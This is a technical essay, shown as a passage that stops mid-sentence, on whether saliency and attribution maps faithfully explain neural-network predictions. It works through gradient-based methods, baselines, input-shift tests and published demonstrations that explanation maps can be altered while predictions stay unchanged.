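# Can saliency maps be trusted? The evidence that some attribution maps are unreliable

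## What is a saliency map, and what would make it trustworthy?

A saliency map gives each part of an input a score for how much it mattered to a machine-learning model's prediction. For a photograph, the parts are usually pixels, and people view the scores as a heatmap over the image, brightest over the pixels that supposedly mattered most. For a sentence, the parts are words. A procedure that produces these scores is called a saliency method. Many papers instead call it feature attribution and its output an attribution map. Since 2017, researchers have argued over whether the scores measure importance to the model.

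People want these maps because nobody can understand a large neural network just by reading it. *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) cites an image classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. A map that highlighted the snow would reveal this, but accuracy figures might never do so. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes a clinician who uses an explanation to check that a diagnosis rests on medically relevant evidence. If the map is wrong, the clinician trusts the model for the wrong reasons.

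### From a photograph to a map

A classifier is a function that takes in numbers and returns one score for each category. For a photograph, the numbers are the brightness of each pixel in red, green and blue. A neural network computes the scores in layers. Each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers from the previous layer by a set of weights, adds up the results and a constant (the bias), and passes the sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training adjusts the weights until the correct category tends to get the highest score.

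That raw score is a logit. The softmax then converts the logits into probabilities by raising e to the power of each logit and dividing by the total. The choice between logit and probability matters for a saliency map, because a class can become more probable when the scores of the other classes fall. For this reason, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, maximised the logit when they generated images that a network would score highly for a chosen class. Their saliency maps also start from the logit.

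The other ingredient is the gradient, which lists, for each input, the rate at which the score changes as that input changes. If the gradient at some pixel is 3, then brightening the pixel by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.03. Backpropagation, the procedure used to train networks, computes the whole list in a single pass from the output back to the input.

Simonyan and colleagues started from the simplest possible classifier, which multiplies each pixel by a weight and adds up the results, so the size of a weight shows how important its pixel is. A deep network is far more complicated, but a linear function approximates it near any particular image, and the weights of that function are the gradient. So they took the gradient of the class score at the image, dropped the minus signs, kept the largest of the three colour values at each pixel, and drew the result. They also converted their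 maps into bounding boxes and entered an object-localisation contest, where the method had an error rate of 46.4% against the winner's 29.9%, although the network had been trained without any object locations. The contest tested how well the maps located objects, but it could not show whether the network relied on those objects.

### Effect of a change, or contribution?

A model with two inputs, f = 2a − b, outputs 1.5 at a = 1 and b = 0.5. Its gradient is (2, −1). A popular alternative, gradient × input, multiplies each gradient by its input and gives (2, −0.5).

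Both scores are right. The −1 means that a small increase in b lowers the output by the same amount. The −0.5 means that the output is 0.5 lower with b at 0.5 than it would be with b at 0. If b were 0, the gradient would still be −1, but gradient × input would be 0. So on images where black is 0, gradient × input always gives a black pixel a score of 0, however much the model depends on that pixel being black.

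Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Better Understanding of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Deep Neural Networks*, call the gradient a local attribution and the contribution a global one, though "global" still refers to a single prediction. They use a model of two investments in which the final capital is 1.05 times the first plus 10 times the second. The second investment ranks far higher by gradient. But if someone puts 1,000 into the first and 10 into the second, the contributions are 1,050 and 100, so the first ranks higher by contribution. A reader who mistakes one kind of map for the other can therefore draw the wrong conclusion even when the map is correct.

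A feature's contribution is measured against a baseline, or reference point, which is an input that stands for "nothing present". *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) argues that a baseline is needed because people assign blame to a cause by imagining it absent. For images, it suggests a black image. The paper also shows why the gradient alone is a poor guide to contribution. The function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) rises from 0 at x = 0 to 1 at x = 1 and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the output is 1, all of it due to x, but the gradient is 0. Multiplying the gradient by the input also gives 0.

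Their remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline x′ to the input x, and multiplies by the distance travelled:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the example, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path from 0 to 2 and 0 on the second half, so its average is 0.5. Multiplying that by the distance of 2 gives 1, the full change in the output. Integrated gradients always satisfy this property, called completeness, which means that the scores sum to the output at the input minus the output at the baseline. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), completeness gives the size and sign of a score a meaning, so a score of 0.3 is 0.3 of the model's output. Methods whose scores are meant to add up to either the change from a baseline or the output itself are decomposition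 methods. Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) call them "attribution methods" in *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, but most other authors use that name for every saliency method.

Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how that sum is divided among the inputs. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives an example. Suppose a model multiplies its two inputs, both equal to 1, so its output is 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients assign 1/2 to each input, but with a baseline of (1, 0), they assign 0 to the first and 1 to the second. Both attributions satisfy completeness for the same prediction, so the result depends on the baseline the user chooses.

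### The other common methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) divides the output score among the neurons of the previous layer, then divides each neuron's share among the layer before that, and so on back to the input. In the basic rule, each neuron's share is proportional to its activation times the connecting weight. On f = 2a − b, the two terms are 2 and −0.5, which sum to 1.5, so dividing the 1.5 in proportion gives (2, −0.5), the same as gradient × input. Ancona and colleagues proved that one common version of LRP, the ε-rule, always matches gradient × input when ReLUs are the network's only nonlinearity. Many other LRP rules can give quite different maps.

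Guided Backpropagation changes the backward pass. Ordinarily, a ReLU blocks the gradient if its input was negative in the forward pass. Guided Backpropagation also discards any negative signal that reaches the ReLU in the backward pass. The resulting maps are no longer the gradient of the model's score, and as Wang and colleagues point out, they cannot show evidence against a class. Guided Backpropagation and many forms of LRP are known as modified backpropagation methods.

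Grad-CAM works on convolutional networks, the standard design for images. Each layer of these networks holds grids of numbers that record where in the picture each learned pattern appears. Grad-CAM takes the grids Aₖ from the last convolutional layer and multiplies each by a weight αₖ, which is the gradient of the class score with respect to the grid's values, averaged over the grid. It then adds the weighted grids and keeps only the positive values: ReLU(Σₖ αₖAₖ). The resulting grid is small, and stretching it over the photograph makes Grad-CAM maps look like soft blobs.

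SmoothGrad is applied on top of another saliency method. It makes many copies of the input, adds random noise to each, computes a map for each noisy copy and averages the maps. Sarpong and Commey explain that when the maps are gradients, their average is exactly the gradient of a smoothed version of the model. If the user takes absolute values before averaging, however, the result is not the gradient of any smoothed model.

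Perturbation methods change the input and observe how the output changes, without using gradients. *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) describes an early version, which covers parts of the image to find which ones the classification depends on. The method is easy to understand, but it has a setting that is easy to overlook, the size of the patch. When Ancona and colleagues tried several sizes on one image, only the bigger patches produced maps that focused on the main subject.

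LIME covers many random combinations of parts, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the combinations closest to the original. The linear model's coefficients are the scores. SHAP uses the Shapley value from cooperative game theory. It adds the features one at a time, measures how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. An exact calculation needs a model evaluation for each of the 2ᵈ subsets of d features, so with more than about 20 features, users estimate the scores instead.

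Integrated gradients, SHAP and covering one input at a time all give the attributions (2, −0.5) for f = 2a − b at a = 1 and b = 0.5, with zero as the baseline. These methods disagree only when the function curves or its inputs interact, and both routinely happen in deep networks.

### Faithful, or only convincing?

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, distinguish plausibility from faithfulness, which researchers had often conflated. Plausibility is how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness is how accurately it reflects the way the model reached its prediction. For the classifier that relied on snow, a map highlighting the wolf's face would be plausible but unfaithful. A map highlighting the snow would be faithful, but a viewer who didn't know the classifier relied on it might dismiss the map.

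Mistaking a plausible explanation for an accurate one is dangerous because people can judge plausibility just by looking. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that looks sensible but is false. They think this may be the worst combination of plausibility and accuracy. They also warn against testing explanations by whether they help people do better at a task. A system could highlight random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model only when the highlights looked good, and their decisions would improve even though the highlights had nothing to do with the model's reasons.

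Jacovi and Goldberg argue against asking experts to grade the maps, because anyone who could judge whether a map was faithful would already understand the model and not need the map. Human judgement of a map measures its plausibility. Comparing maps with boxes that people have drawn around the objects has much the same problem, since the boxes record where a person would look.

### Why there is no answer key

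For an ordinary trained network, nobody has a correct saliency map to compare against. Kindermans and colleagues describe the problem as circular, because finding the correct map would require full insight into how the model reaches a decision, and the maps were supposed to provide that insight. We can inspect every weight in the network, but millions of weights don't show which pixels mattered.

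Even a perfect understanding of the model may not settle which saliency map is correct. Wang and colleagues point out that a map has as many unknown scores as the input has features, but only one prediction constrains them, so infinitely many maps fit. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients credit the whole output to the input whose value is 1, because it is the smaller one all the way along the path from the baseline to the actual inputs. The Shapley calculation gives each input half the credit, because the output stays at zero unless both are present. Sundararajan and colleagues call it "somewhat subjective" to prefer one answer, and it is hard to see what further fact about the model would decide between them, since the question of how much each input contributed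 has not been defined exactly.

This also makes errors hard to trace. Suppose a map for a photograph of a butterfly highlights the leaf it sits on. The method may have failed, or the network may use leaves to recognise butterflies. Sundararajan and colleagues could not think of an empirical test that would separate a faulty model from a faulty method, so they turned to axioms, properties that any acceptable method ought to have. Axioms rule out some methods, but requiring completeness and choosing a baseline still left two defensible answers for the smaller-of-two model.

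Researchers have therefore measured faithfulness by proxy. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) observes that most work still defines the term informally or through particular tests, which can conflict. Two standard tests for text are sufficiency (keep only the highlighted words and see whether the prediction stays the same) and comprehensiveness (delete the highlighted words and see whether it changes). For example, suppose a model calls a film review positive if it contains either "superb" or "brilliant", and a review contains both. An explanation that highlights only "superb" gets a perfect score on sufficiency and zero on comprehensiveness. A third measure, infidelity, is the average squared difference between the change in output that the explanation's scores predict when the input is disturbed and the change that actually happens. Shanklin and colleagues prove that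 any two of these three measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite order.

Faithfulness is still a meaningful idea. A map is a drastic summary of a large computation, so it must lose something, and Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that a strictly faithful explanation is a "unicorn". They propose treating faithfulness as a matter of degree and asking whether an explanation is faithful enough for a given model and kind of input. That seems right, and the practical problem is then to find maps that are clearly not faithful enough.

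### Three ways to catch a bad map

Even without knowing what the correct map is, a tester can still look for behaviour that no accurate map would show. One warning sign is a map that changes when the model's behaviour does not. Kindermans and colleagues tested for this using a requirement they call input invariance: a map should respond to a transformation of the input only as the model does. Another warning sign is a map that stays the same when the model changes. Testers can check for this with a randomization test, in which they scramble what the network has learned and draw the map again.

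A method needs to avoid both failures, because avoiding only one is easy. A program that traced the outlines of objects without using the network would draw the same map after any change that left the photograph's outlines alone, but it would also draw that map for a network with random weights. A program that returned new random static each time would produce a different map whenever the model changed, but it would also do so when the model stayed the same.

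A map that avoids both failures can still be wrong. If we reverse its scores so that the least important pixel is the brightest, the reversed map changes exactly when the original does, but it highlights the wrong pixels. We therefore also have to check whether the highlighted pixels matter to the prediction. The obvious way is a removal test, which deletes the highest-scoring pixels and measures whether the class score falls further than when other pixels are deleted. But Sundararajan and colleagues pointed out in 2017 that an image with deleted pixels is unlike the images the network was trained on, and its score may fall for that reason alone.

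## Can shifting the input change the map but not the prediction?

Some image pipelines store black as 0 and white as 1, while others store black as −1 and white as 0. The two encodings differ by a constant, and a network built for one needs only a small adjustment to make the same predictions on the other. Kindermans and colleagues used this to test saliency methods. Input invariance requires the map to stay the same when the picture and the prediction do, and several popular methods failed to meet this requirement.

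Sundararajan and colleagues had already proposed a related axiom, implementation invariance, which requires that two networks have the same maps if they give the same output for every input. The new test also shifts the inputs. Kindermans and colleagues first presented it at a workshop in 2017 and published it in the collection *Explainable AI* in 2019.

### How the shift cancels out

Before its nonlinearity, a neuron in the first layer computes w·x plus a bias, where w is its list of weights and x is the input. Suppose we add the same list of numbers, m, to every input the network will ever see. The neuron's sum then rises by w·m. We can cancel this by changing the bias:

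new bias = old bias − w·m

The neuron now computes w·x + w·m + old bias − w·m, which equals w·x + old bias, the same value as before. Each first-layer neuron gets its own correction, with no retraining, so the later layers receive the same inputs as before and the output is the same for every image. The gradient with respect to the input is also the same, because the weights have not changed.

The model f = 2a − b from the previous section can illustrate how this shift affects a map. Its weights are (2, −1), its bias is 0, and its output at the input (1, 0.5) is 1.5. Adding m = (−1, −1) changes the input to (0, −0.5). Since w·m = −2 + 1 = −1, the new bias is 0 − (−1) = 1. The output is still 2 × 0 − (−0.5) + 1 = 1.5.

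Gradient × input, however, goes from (2, −0.5) to (0, 0.5). Input a had by far the larger score, and its score is now 0. Input b was scored as lowering the output and is now scored as raising it. The scores now add up to 0.5 instead of 1.5, because the other 1 is in the bias, which gradient × input doesn't assign to any input.

Integrated gradients can avoid this. If the user always takes the smallest value in the data as the baseline, the baseline is (0, 0) in the original encoding and (−1, −1) after the shift. The input minus the baseline is (1, 0.5) in both cases, so the scores stay at (2, −0.5). But if the user leaves the baseline at (0, 0) after the shift, integrated gradients give (0, 0.5), the same as gradient × input.

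### The experiment on handwritten digits

Kindermans and colleagues ran the test on MNIST, a set of small images of handwritten digits, white on black. They trained a network with three layers of 1,024 ReLU neurons for ten passes through the data, with pixel values from 0 to 1. Then they subtracted 1 from every pixel and corrected the biases to get a second network for values from −1 to 0. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. The researchers compared each method's heatmaps for the two networks.

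They write that they use a convolutional network, but they describe a multilayer perceptron, in which every first-layer neuron connects to every pixel. The difference matters for the more complex shifts below because a convolutional layer uses the same bias at every position in the image. Correcting that bias can cancel a uniform change in brightness but not a pattern that varies across the image.

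The plain gradient, Guided Backpropagation and PatternNet produced identical heatmaps for the two networks. PatternNet, which some of the same researchers had introduced earlier that year, sends the signal backwards through patterns estimated from the data. All three methods use the input only to determine which neurons are active, and the shift doesn't change that. Kindermans and colleagues add that the methods would fail if the two networks had different weights, even if every prediction matched. This doesn't hold for the plain gradient, because two functions that are equal everywhere also have equal slopes.

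The methods that failed were decomposition methods. Gradient × input failed for the reason the small example shows. Integrated gradients failed with a baseline of zeros but passed with a "black" baseline, a uniform image of the smallest pixel value in the dataset. Kindermans and colleagues also tested deep Taylor decomposition, a relative of LRP in which each neuron divides its score according to how far its inputs are from a chosen root point, which serves as a baseline. With a root point of zero, this method is the basic form of LRP, and it failed. It fails badly on f = 2a − b, where the two terms are 0 and 0.5 after the shift, so b gets all of the output of 1.5 even though it lowered the output before the shift.

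SmoothGrad only averages another method's maps, so it did not change whether that method passed the test. It passed when applied to the gradient and failed when applied to gradient × input.

### A checkerboard and a cat

A black baseline stops working when the shift is itself a picture. Kindermans and colleagues added a checkerboard to every digit and corrected the network's biases to cancel it, so the predictions were again unchanged. But an image with no digit is now a checkerboard, while the baseline is still uniform. The difference between input and baseline therefore contains the checkerboard, which appears in the map.

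In the small model, a shift of m = (−1, 0) makes the input (0, 0.5). The smallest value in the shifted data is −1, so the baseline is (−1, −1). Integrated gradients then give (2, −1.5) instead of (2, −0.5), which triples the score of b even though the shift leaves b unchanged.

Kindermans and colleagues then showed that someone could choose the map in advance. Suppose you want gradient × input to produce the map ŝ for a certain image x. The gradient does not depend on the shift, so you can solve for the shift directly, pixel by pixel:

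m = ŝ / (∂f/∂x) − x

The shifted image x + m is then ŝ divided by the gradient, so the method gets ŝ when it multiplies the image by the gradient. To make the small model's map (3, 3), we divide (3, 3) by the gradient (2, −1), which gives a shifted input of (1.5, −3). The shift is (0.5, −3.5) and the new bias is −4.5. The output is unchanged at 3 + 3 − 4.5 = 1.5, and the scores are the (3, 3) we chose.

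For ŝ they used a hand-drawn cat. They clipped every entry of the shift to between −0.3 and 0.3 so that the digit stayed visible in the image. Without the clipping, they say, the map would have shown only the cat. Even with clipping, the maps from gradient × input, LRP and integrated gradients with either baseline visibly showed a cat as the explanation for why the network had recognised a digit.

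| Method | Subtract 1 from every pixel | Add a checkerboard | Add the cat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | fails | fails | fails |
| Integrated gradients, zero baseline | fails | fails | fails |
| Integrated gradients, black baseline | passes | fails | fails |
| LRP (zero root point) | fails | fails | fails |
| PatternAttribution | passes | passes | passes |

This attack requires a lot of access, because the attacker has to control both the preprocessing and the network's biases. Kindermans and colleagues accept that anyone looking at the map would notice a cat. They worry more about audio and language, where people can't check a map at a glance and an accidental distortion could be mistaken for an explanation.

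### Why PatternAttribution passes

PatternAttribution, from the same paper as PatternNet, is a form of deep Taylor decomposition that estimates its root point from the data. For a linear neuron with output y, it computes

a = cov[x, y] / (w·cov[x, y])

and gives each input the share wᵢaᵢ of the neuron's score. The covariance measures how the inputs vary together with the output, and adding a constant to a variable does not change how it varies. So the shares are the same after any constant shift, cats included.

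This guarantee covers only shifts. Suppose the two inputs of f = 2a − b vary independently and by equal amounts. The formula then gives a share of 0.8 to a and 0.2 to b, whatever their values. At (1, 0.5) the scores are (1.2, 0.3), so b gets positive credit although it enters the model with a minus sign. At (1, 0) b still gets a fifth of the credit. These scores don't show how b affected this prediction, though they may reasonably describe which directions in the data carry the signal. PatternAttribution also failed a subsequent test of whether a map depends on the later layers of the network.

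### Does zero mean the same thing in both encodings?

An obvious objection to the whole test is that the scores should change, because the shift changes what each input is compared with. Zero means black in the original encoding and white after subtracting 1, so when gradient × input gave (0, 0.5) for the shifted model, it was measuring each input against white. Input a was already fully white, so it made no difference. Input b was half as bright as white, which raised the output from 1, the model's output for an all-white input, to 1.5. Both scores are correct for that comparison, and a map that stayed the same after the shift would be wrong.

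Work on attribution axioms already included a form of invariance that allows for this. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) defines affine scale invariance as the requirement that a feature's zero point and units should not affect its score. If we replace a feature xᵢ by c·xᵢ + d, adjust the model to undo the change, and convert the baseline in the same way, the scores must not change. The usual example is temperature. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (2022) explains that a model built for Fahrenheit and then adapted to Celsius should yield the same attributions, as long as the input and the baseline are the same actual temperatures.

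The digit experiment is the special case c = 1, with one value of d for each pixel, but affine scale invariance also moves the baseline along with the data. Integrated gradients always satisfy it, because (x + m) − (x′ + m) = x − x′ and the gradients along the path are unchanged, whether m is a uniform shift, the checkerboard or the cat. This was already known in 2017, since Sun and Sundararajan (2011) had proved it in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions* for a family of methods that includes the one integrated gradients come from.

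So integrated gradients failed these tests because the baseline didn't move with the input. The black baseline passed the uniform shift only because Kindermans and colleagues recomputed the smallest pixel value after shifting the data. It failed on the checkerboard because they took one minimum for the whole image. If they had taken a separate minimum for each pixel, the baseline would have shifted by the same checkerboard, and the maps would have matched.

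Gradient × input cannot use this defence, because it has no adjustable baseline. Its reference is whatever value the encoding stores as 0. Suppose a model's output rises by 2 for each degree Celsius. At freezing point, gradient × input gives the temperature a score of 0. In Fahrenheit, the slope is about 1.11 per degree and freezing point is 32, so the score is about 35.6. The score depends on the choice of unit, so neither number can be read as how much the temperature mattered. Integrated gradients with a baseline of 10 °C (50 °F) gives −20 in both units. The complaint of Kindermans and colleagues seems to me entirely fair for gradient × input, and for LRP with a zero root point.

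The plain gradient passes every constant shift, but in the temperature example its score drops from 2 to 1.11 when the units change. This hardly matters for pixels, because they all share one scale and their ranking stays the same. But in a table that mixes ages, incomes and blood pressures, a change of units can change how the features rank.

Quantus, a software toolkit for evaluating explanations, now includes the shift test as a metric. The test adds a constant to the input, −1 by default, corrects the model's bias and checks whether the attributions stay the same. The result depends on the attribution method's settings as well as the method itself. Integrated gradients will fail if the user's code fixes the baseline at zero and pass if the code recomputes a black baseline. Because the test supports only constant shifts, a pass does not rule out problems under a checkerboard shift.

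Satisfying the stricter axiom doesn't make a method trustworthy either. One version of SHAP handles an absent feature by averaging the model's output over the training examples that match the input on the features still present. According to Sundararajan and Najmi, this version always satisfies affine scale invariance. In their two-feature case, the model computes y² and ignores x. For a rare example in which both equal 5, the method splits the credit evenly and gives x about 11.25. In a linear model of diabetes progression trained on data from 442 patients, seven of the ten features played no part in the prediction, but the method still gave them non-zero scores.

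### Does normalizing the data settle it?

Many pipelines subtract the average training image from every input before the network sees it. A shift that adds m to every image also adds m to the average, so the subtraction removes the shift. Kindermans and colleagues point out that many of the methods they tested would pass if normalization countered the shift. They did not think this was a systematic solution, because normalization would not remove other transformations. Subtracting a single average brightness, for instance, would leave the checkerboard in place.

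Normalization also has a side effect that is easy to miss. It makes 0 stand for the average image, so gradient × input now measures everything against that. If the average input to the small model is (0.5, 0.5), the normalized input is (0.5, 0) and the scores are (1, 0). We now have three maps for one prediction:

| "Nothing present" means | Output there | Score of a | Score of b |
|---|---|---|---|
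| Black, (0, 0) | 0 | 2 | −0.5 |
| Average grey, (0.5, 0.5) | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| White, (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |

All three rows satisfy completeness. Normalizing makes the map stable because everyone then uses the same row of this table. This stability is useful, but it doesn't show that the average is the right thing to compare with.

### Which baseline, then?

Kindermans and colleagues anticipated this problem. In tests on ordinary photographs with VGG16, a widely used image network, they got visibly different maps from the same method by changing only its reference point. They called for research into how to choose reference points that guarantee reliability without case-by-case fixes.

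Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, examine this question for integrated gradients. They describe a medical model that has correctly learned that very low blood sugar is dangerous. If a patient's blood sugar were 0, which would be fatal, integrated gradients with a baseline of zeros would give it no importance, because the input equals the baseline. The same problem occurs with photographs. With a black baseline, the black parts of a killer whale get no importance, and changing the baseline to another colour only moves the problem to parts of that colour.

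They went through the alternatives, and each has a defect of its own:

- The image farthest from the input within the valid pixel range avoids the blind spot, but it contains a lot of information about the input, so it is a poor stand-in for nothing.
- A blurred copy of the photograph favours fine detail, because a pixel that resembles its neighbours barely changes when blurred.
- Random noise will match some pixels by chance and hide them, unless the user averages over many draws.
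- Real training images, averaged in the same way, give a method called expected gradients, which needs more computation for its scores to settle.

Expected gradients have an advantage here because their baselines come from the training data. A constant shift in the data shifts the baselines too, so it can't change the map. But the user has still chosen to compare the input with typical images, and someone else might want a different comparison.

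Sturmfels and colleagues also tried to find the best baseline by removing the pixels that each version of the method ranked highest and measuring how far the score fell. Training images and uniform noise did best on most variants of this test. The blurred baseline did equally well when the test removed pixels by blurring them. That result is suspicious because the test and the method then both use blurring to represent missing pixels. The researchers did not name a best baseline.

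Some researchers see no need to fix the attributions' dependence on the baseline. In *Carefully choose the baseline* (2022), climate researchers trained a network to predict global average temperature from yearly temperature maps, and found that the size and spatial pattern of the attributions changed greatly with the baseline. They regard this as useful because a scientist can choose the baseline to suit the question, and they ask only that everyone think about the choice and state it. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) takes much the same position, using the Lorenz-63 system, a simple model of chaotic flow whose path loops around two lobes. With the average state as the baseline, the maps treated the lobes roughly alike, and another baseline gave a different picture. The paper argues that neither is wrong, but that a variable can look important merely because its value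 is far from the baseline.

Sundararajan and Najmi give the best case for treating the baseline as a useful setting. In their example, a bank has refused someone a loan, and the applicant wants to know what to do about it. If the baseline has the same age as the applicant, age gets a score of zero, and the explanation covers only things the applicant can change, such as getting a high school diploma. Sundararajan and Najmi admit that this approach requires work from the person who chooses the baseline and from everyone who reads the result, and that sometimes no choice is compelling.

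I find this persuasive for loans and climate models, where people can say what they want to compare, but it helps less with photographs. The climate researchers think a single uninformative baseline should be enough for classifiers, but the killer whale is a counterexample if that baseline is a black image. It is hard to say what an uninformative photograph looks like, and a heatmap alone doesn't show which baseline its maker chose.

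### The same demand with a single network

One weakness of the shift test is that it compares two networks, whose different biases would give different outputs for the same input. *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2023) cites the shift experiment and develops a version that needs only one network. The test applies to networks whose predictions do not change under some rearrangement of the input, such as sliding a heartbeat recording in time and wrapping the end around to the start. If the network treats the two recordings identically, the map should slide along with the heartbeat. A method's score is the average cosine similarity between the map of the rearranged input and the rearranged map of the original, where 1 is perfect agreement.

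The argument about what zero means does not apply here, because the encoding stays the same. Some methods still scored below 1. In one example, the network assigned the same probability of "T-shirt" to an image before and after the rearrangement, but a variant of SHAP that uses gradients produced clearly different maps. The cause was again the baseline. Crabbé and van der Schaar proved that methods based on gradients or perturbations score a perfect 1 if the rearrangement also leaves the baseline unchanged. This variant of SHAP used random noise as its baseline, which changes when shifted, whereas a constant baseline does not.

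The guarantee holds only if the rearrangement leaves the network's predictions exactly the same, and for many networks they change slightly. Crabbé and van der Schaar tracked an image classifier during training and found that its predictions stayed almost unchanged when they rotated or reflected the pictures, but its gradients stopped rotating and reflecting to match. Maps from methods that rely on those gradients also became much less consistent.

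## What other changes alter the map while the prediction stays the same?

The plain gradient passed the constant-shift test, but another change to the model can alter it. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, add the same function g of the input to every logit. The class probabilities stay exactly the same for every image, but the gradient of each logit can become almost anything.

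The algebra takes two lines:

e^(fᵢ + g) / Σⱼ e^(fⱼ + g) = (e^g · e^fᵢ) / (e^g · Σⱼ e^fⱼ) = e^fᵢ / Σⱼ e^fⱼ

∇(fᵢ + g) = ∇fᵢ + ∇g

In the softmax on the first line, e^g appears in both the numerator and the denominator, so it cancels. The map on the second line still includes the gradient of g. To get a map ŝ for a given image, someone only needs a g whose gradient at that image is ŝ − ∇fᵢ.

Suppose 2a − b, the small model from the earlier sections, is the logit for "cat", and the logit for "dog" is b. At a = 1 and b = 0.5, the logits are 1.5 and 0.5, which makes "cat" 73% likely. Adding g = 4b − 2a to both logits changes them to 3b and 5b − 2a. Their values at this input stay the same, and the probabilities stay the same at every input. But the gradient of the "cat" logit changes from (2, −1) to (0, 3). The score for a, which was the larger of the two, drops to zero, and the score for b changes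 from negative to positive.

If someone wants to explain the logit itself, two networks with different logits are different models, and their maps can reasonably differ. But part of the logit's slope then has no influence on which class the network predicts, and the map doesn't show which part.

Ordinary training doesn't rule out such a g, even though nobody would have an honest reason to add one. The standard training loss depends only on the probabilities, so g doesn't affect it. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore found it puzzling that logit gradients in ordinary networks look sensible. They hypothesized that the logits also act as a rough model of what the images in each class look like, and that the gradient reflects this hidden model more than the classification. To test this, they trained versions of one network on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, and pushed the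 hidden model closer to the real data in some versions and further from it in others. The closer the hidden model was to the data, the better the gradient identified pixels that the network didn't need.

Srinivas and Fleuret also tested each version's maps on the ordinary network. Maps from the closer-fitting networks identified its dispensable pixels better than its own gradient did. This may only mean that the ordinary network's gradient is noisy, but it is a problem for anyone who reads the gradient as a record of one particular network's reasons. They advise practitioners to avoid tools based on logit gradients, which include Grad-CAM and the original maps of Simonyan and colleagues.

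### Would the gradient of the probability be safer?

Using gradients of the probabilities protects against this trick, because two models that give the same probabilities everywhere also have the same probability gradients. Both versions of the cat-and-dog model give (0.39, −0.39). The gradient of the difference between two logits is also unaffected, because g cancels. These gradients measure what favours "cat" over "dog", which is slightly different from what raises the "cat" logit alone. Input b now counts as much as a, since it both lowers the "cat" logit and raises the "dog" logit.

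Confident predictions cause a new problem because they shrink the probability gradient. With two classes, this gradient is p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits. That factor is about 0.2 when p is 73% and about 0.001 when p is 99.9%. Srinivas and Fleuret point out that the gradient of the loss shrinks in the same way, so noise left over from training can easily outweigh it.

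The protection also requires the predictions to match exactly. Srinivas and Fleuret imagine adding a ripple of height ε and frequency m to the loss. The loss changes by at most ε, but its slope with respect to each input can change by up to m × ε. With a height of 0.001 and a frequency of 10,000, the slope at a pixel can change by 10. Real networks are unlikely to contain such a regular ripple, but two networks can still make nearly identical predictions and have very different gradients.

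### Nearly identical photographs, different maps

The map can also change when the network stays fixed and only the photograph is altered. In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) took 512 ImageNet photographs that SqueezeNet, a pre-trained image classifier, had labelled correctly. They looked for alterations too small to see that would change the map but not the label. In their illustrated examples, no pixel changed by more than 8, presumably on the usual scale from 0 to 255. They tested the gradient, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT, a method related to LRP that compares each neuron's activation with its value on a reference input.

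The search changed the image in 300 small steps, each chosen to alter the map further. Of the images that kept their original label, it selected the one whose map had changed most. One version lowered the scores of the pixels that had ranked highest. Another moved the map's centre of mass as far as possible, and a targeted version concentrated the scores in a region the attacker chose.

They compared maps by rank correlation and by counting how many of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000. When every pixel was randomly moved up or down by 8, less than 30% of the top 1,000 stayed there on average, for all three methods. The changes found by search altered the maps far more on both measures, and the network's confidence hardly changed. Integrated gradients maps were the hardest to alter. In a photograph that the network labelled "trailer truck", the targeted search moved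 the focus of all three maps to a cloud above the truck.

The 30% figure is less serious than it sounds. In a photograph 224 pixels square, the top 1,000 pixels are about 2% of the total, so scattered highlights could shift sideways by one pixel and lose most of their overlap with the original top 1,000 while looking the same to a viewer. Ghorbani and colleagues also found that random noise did not substantially change the overall shape of the maps. Small shifts of this kind do not explain the cloud example.

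Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019), in *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, searched for slightly altered photographs whose entire saliency map would match a target chosen in advance, with a penalty for any change in the network's output. An altered picture of a dog produced the map of a cat, and another picture produced a map that spelled out "this explanation was manipulated". They attacked six saliency methods on VGG16, using 100 random images for each, and repeated the gradient attack on three other networks. On VGG16 the predicted label never changed, and the median change in the network's output was around 0.001. PatternAttribution, which had passed every constant-shift test, also failed. The attacker needs to know the network's weights but doesn't need control over the network.

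*Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (Dombrowski, Anders and colleagues, 2020) also cites work in which researchers altered a model so that its predictions stayed almost the same but its saliency maps became misleading.

### Why the gradient swings

A toy network from the 2020 paper makes the mechanism visible. Without its scaling constant, it computes

f = ReLU(a + b) + ReLU(a − b)

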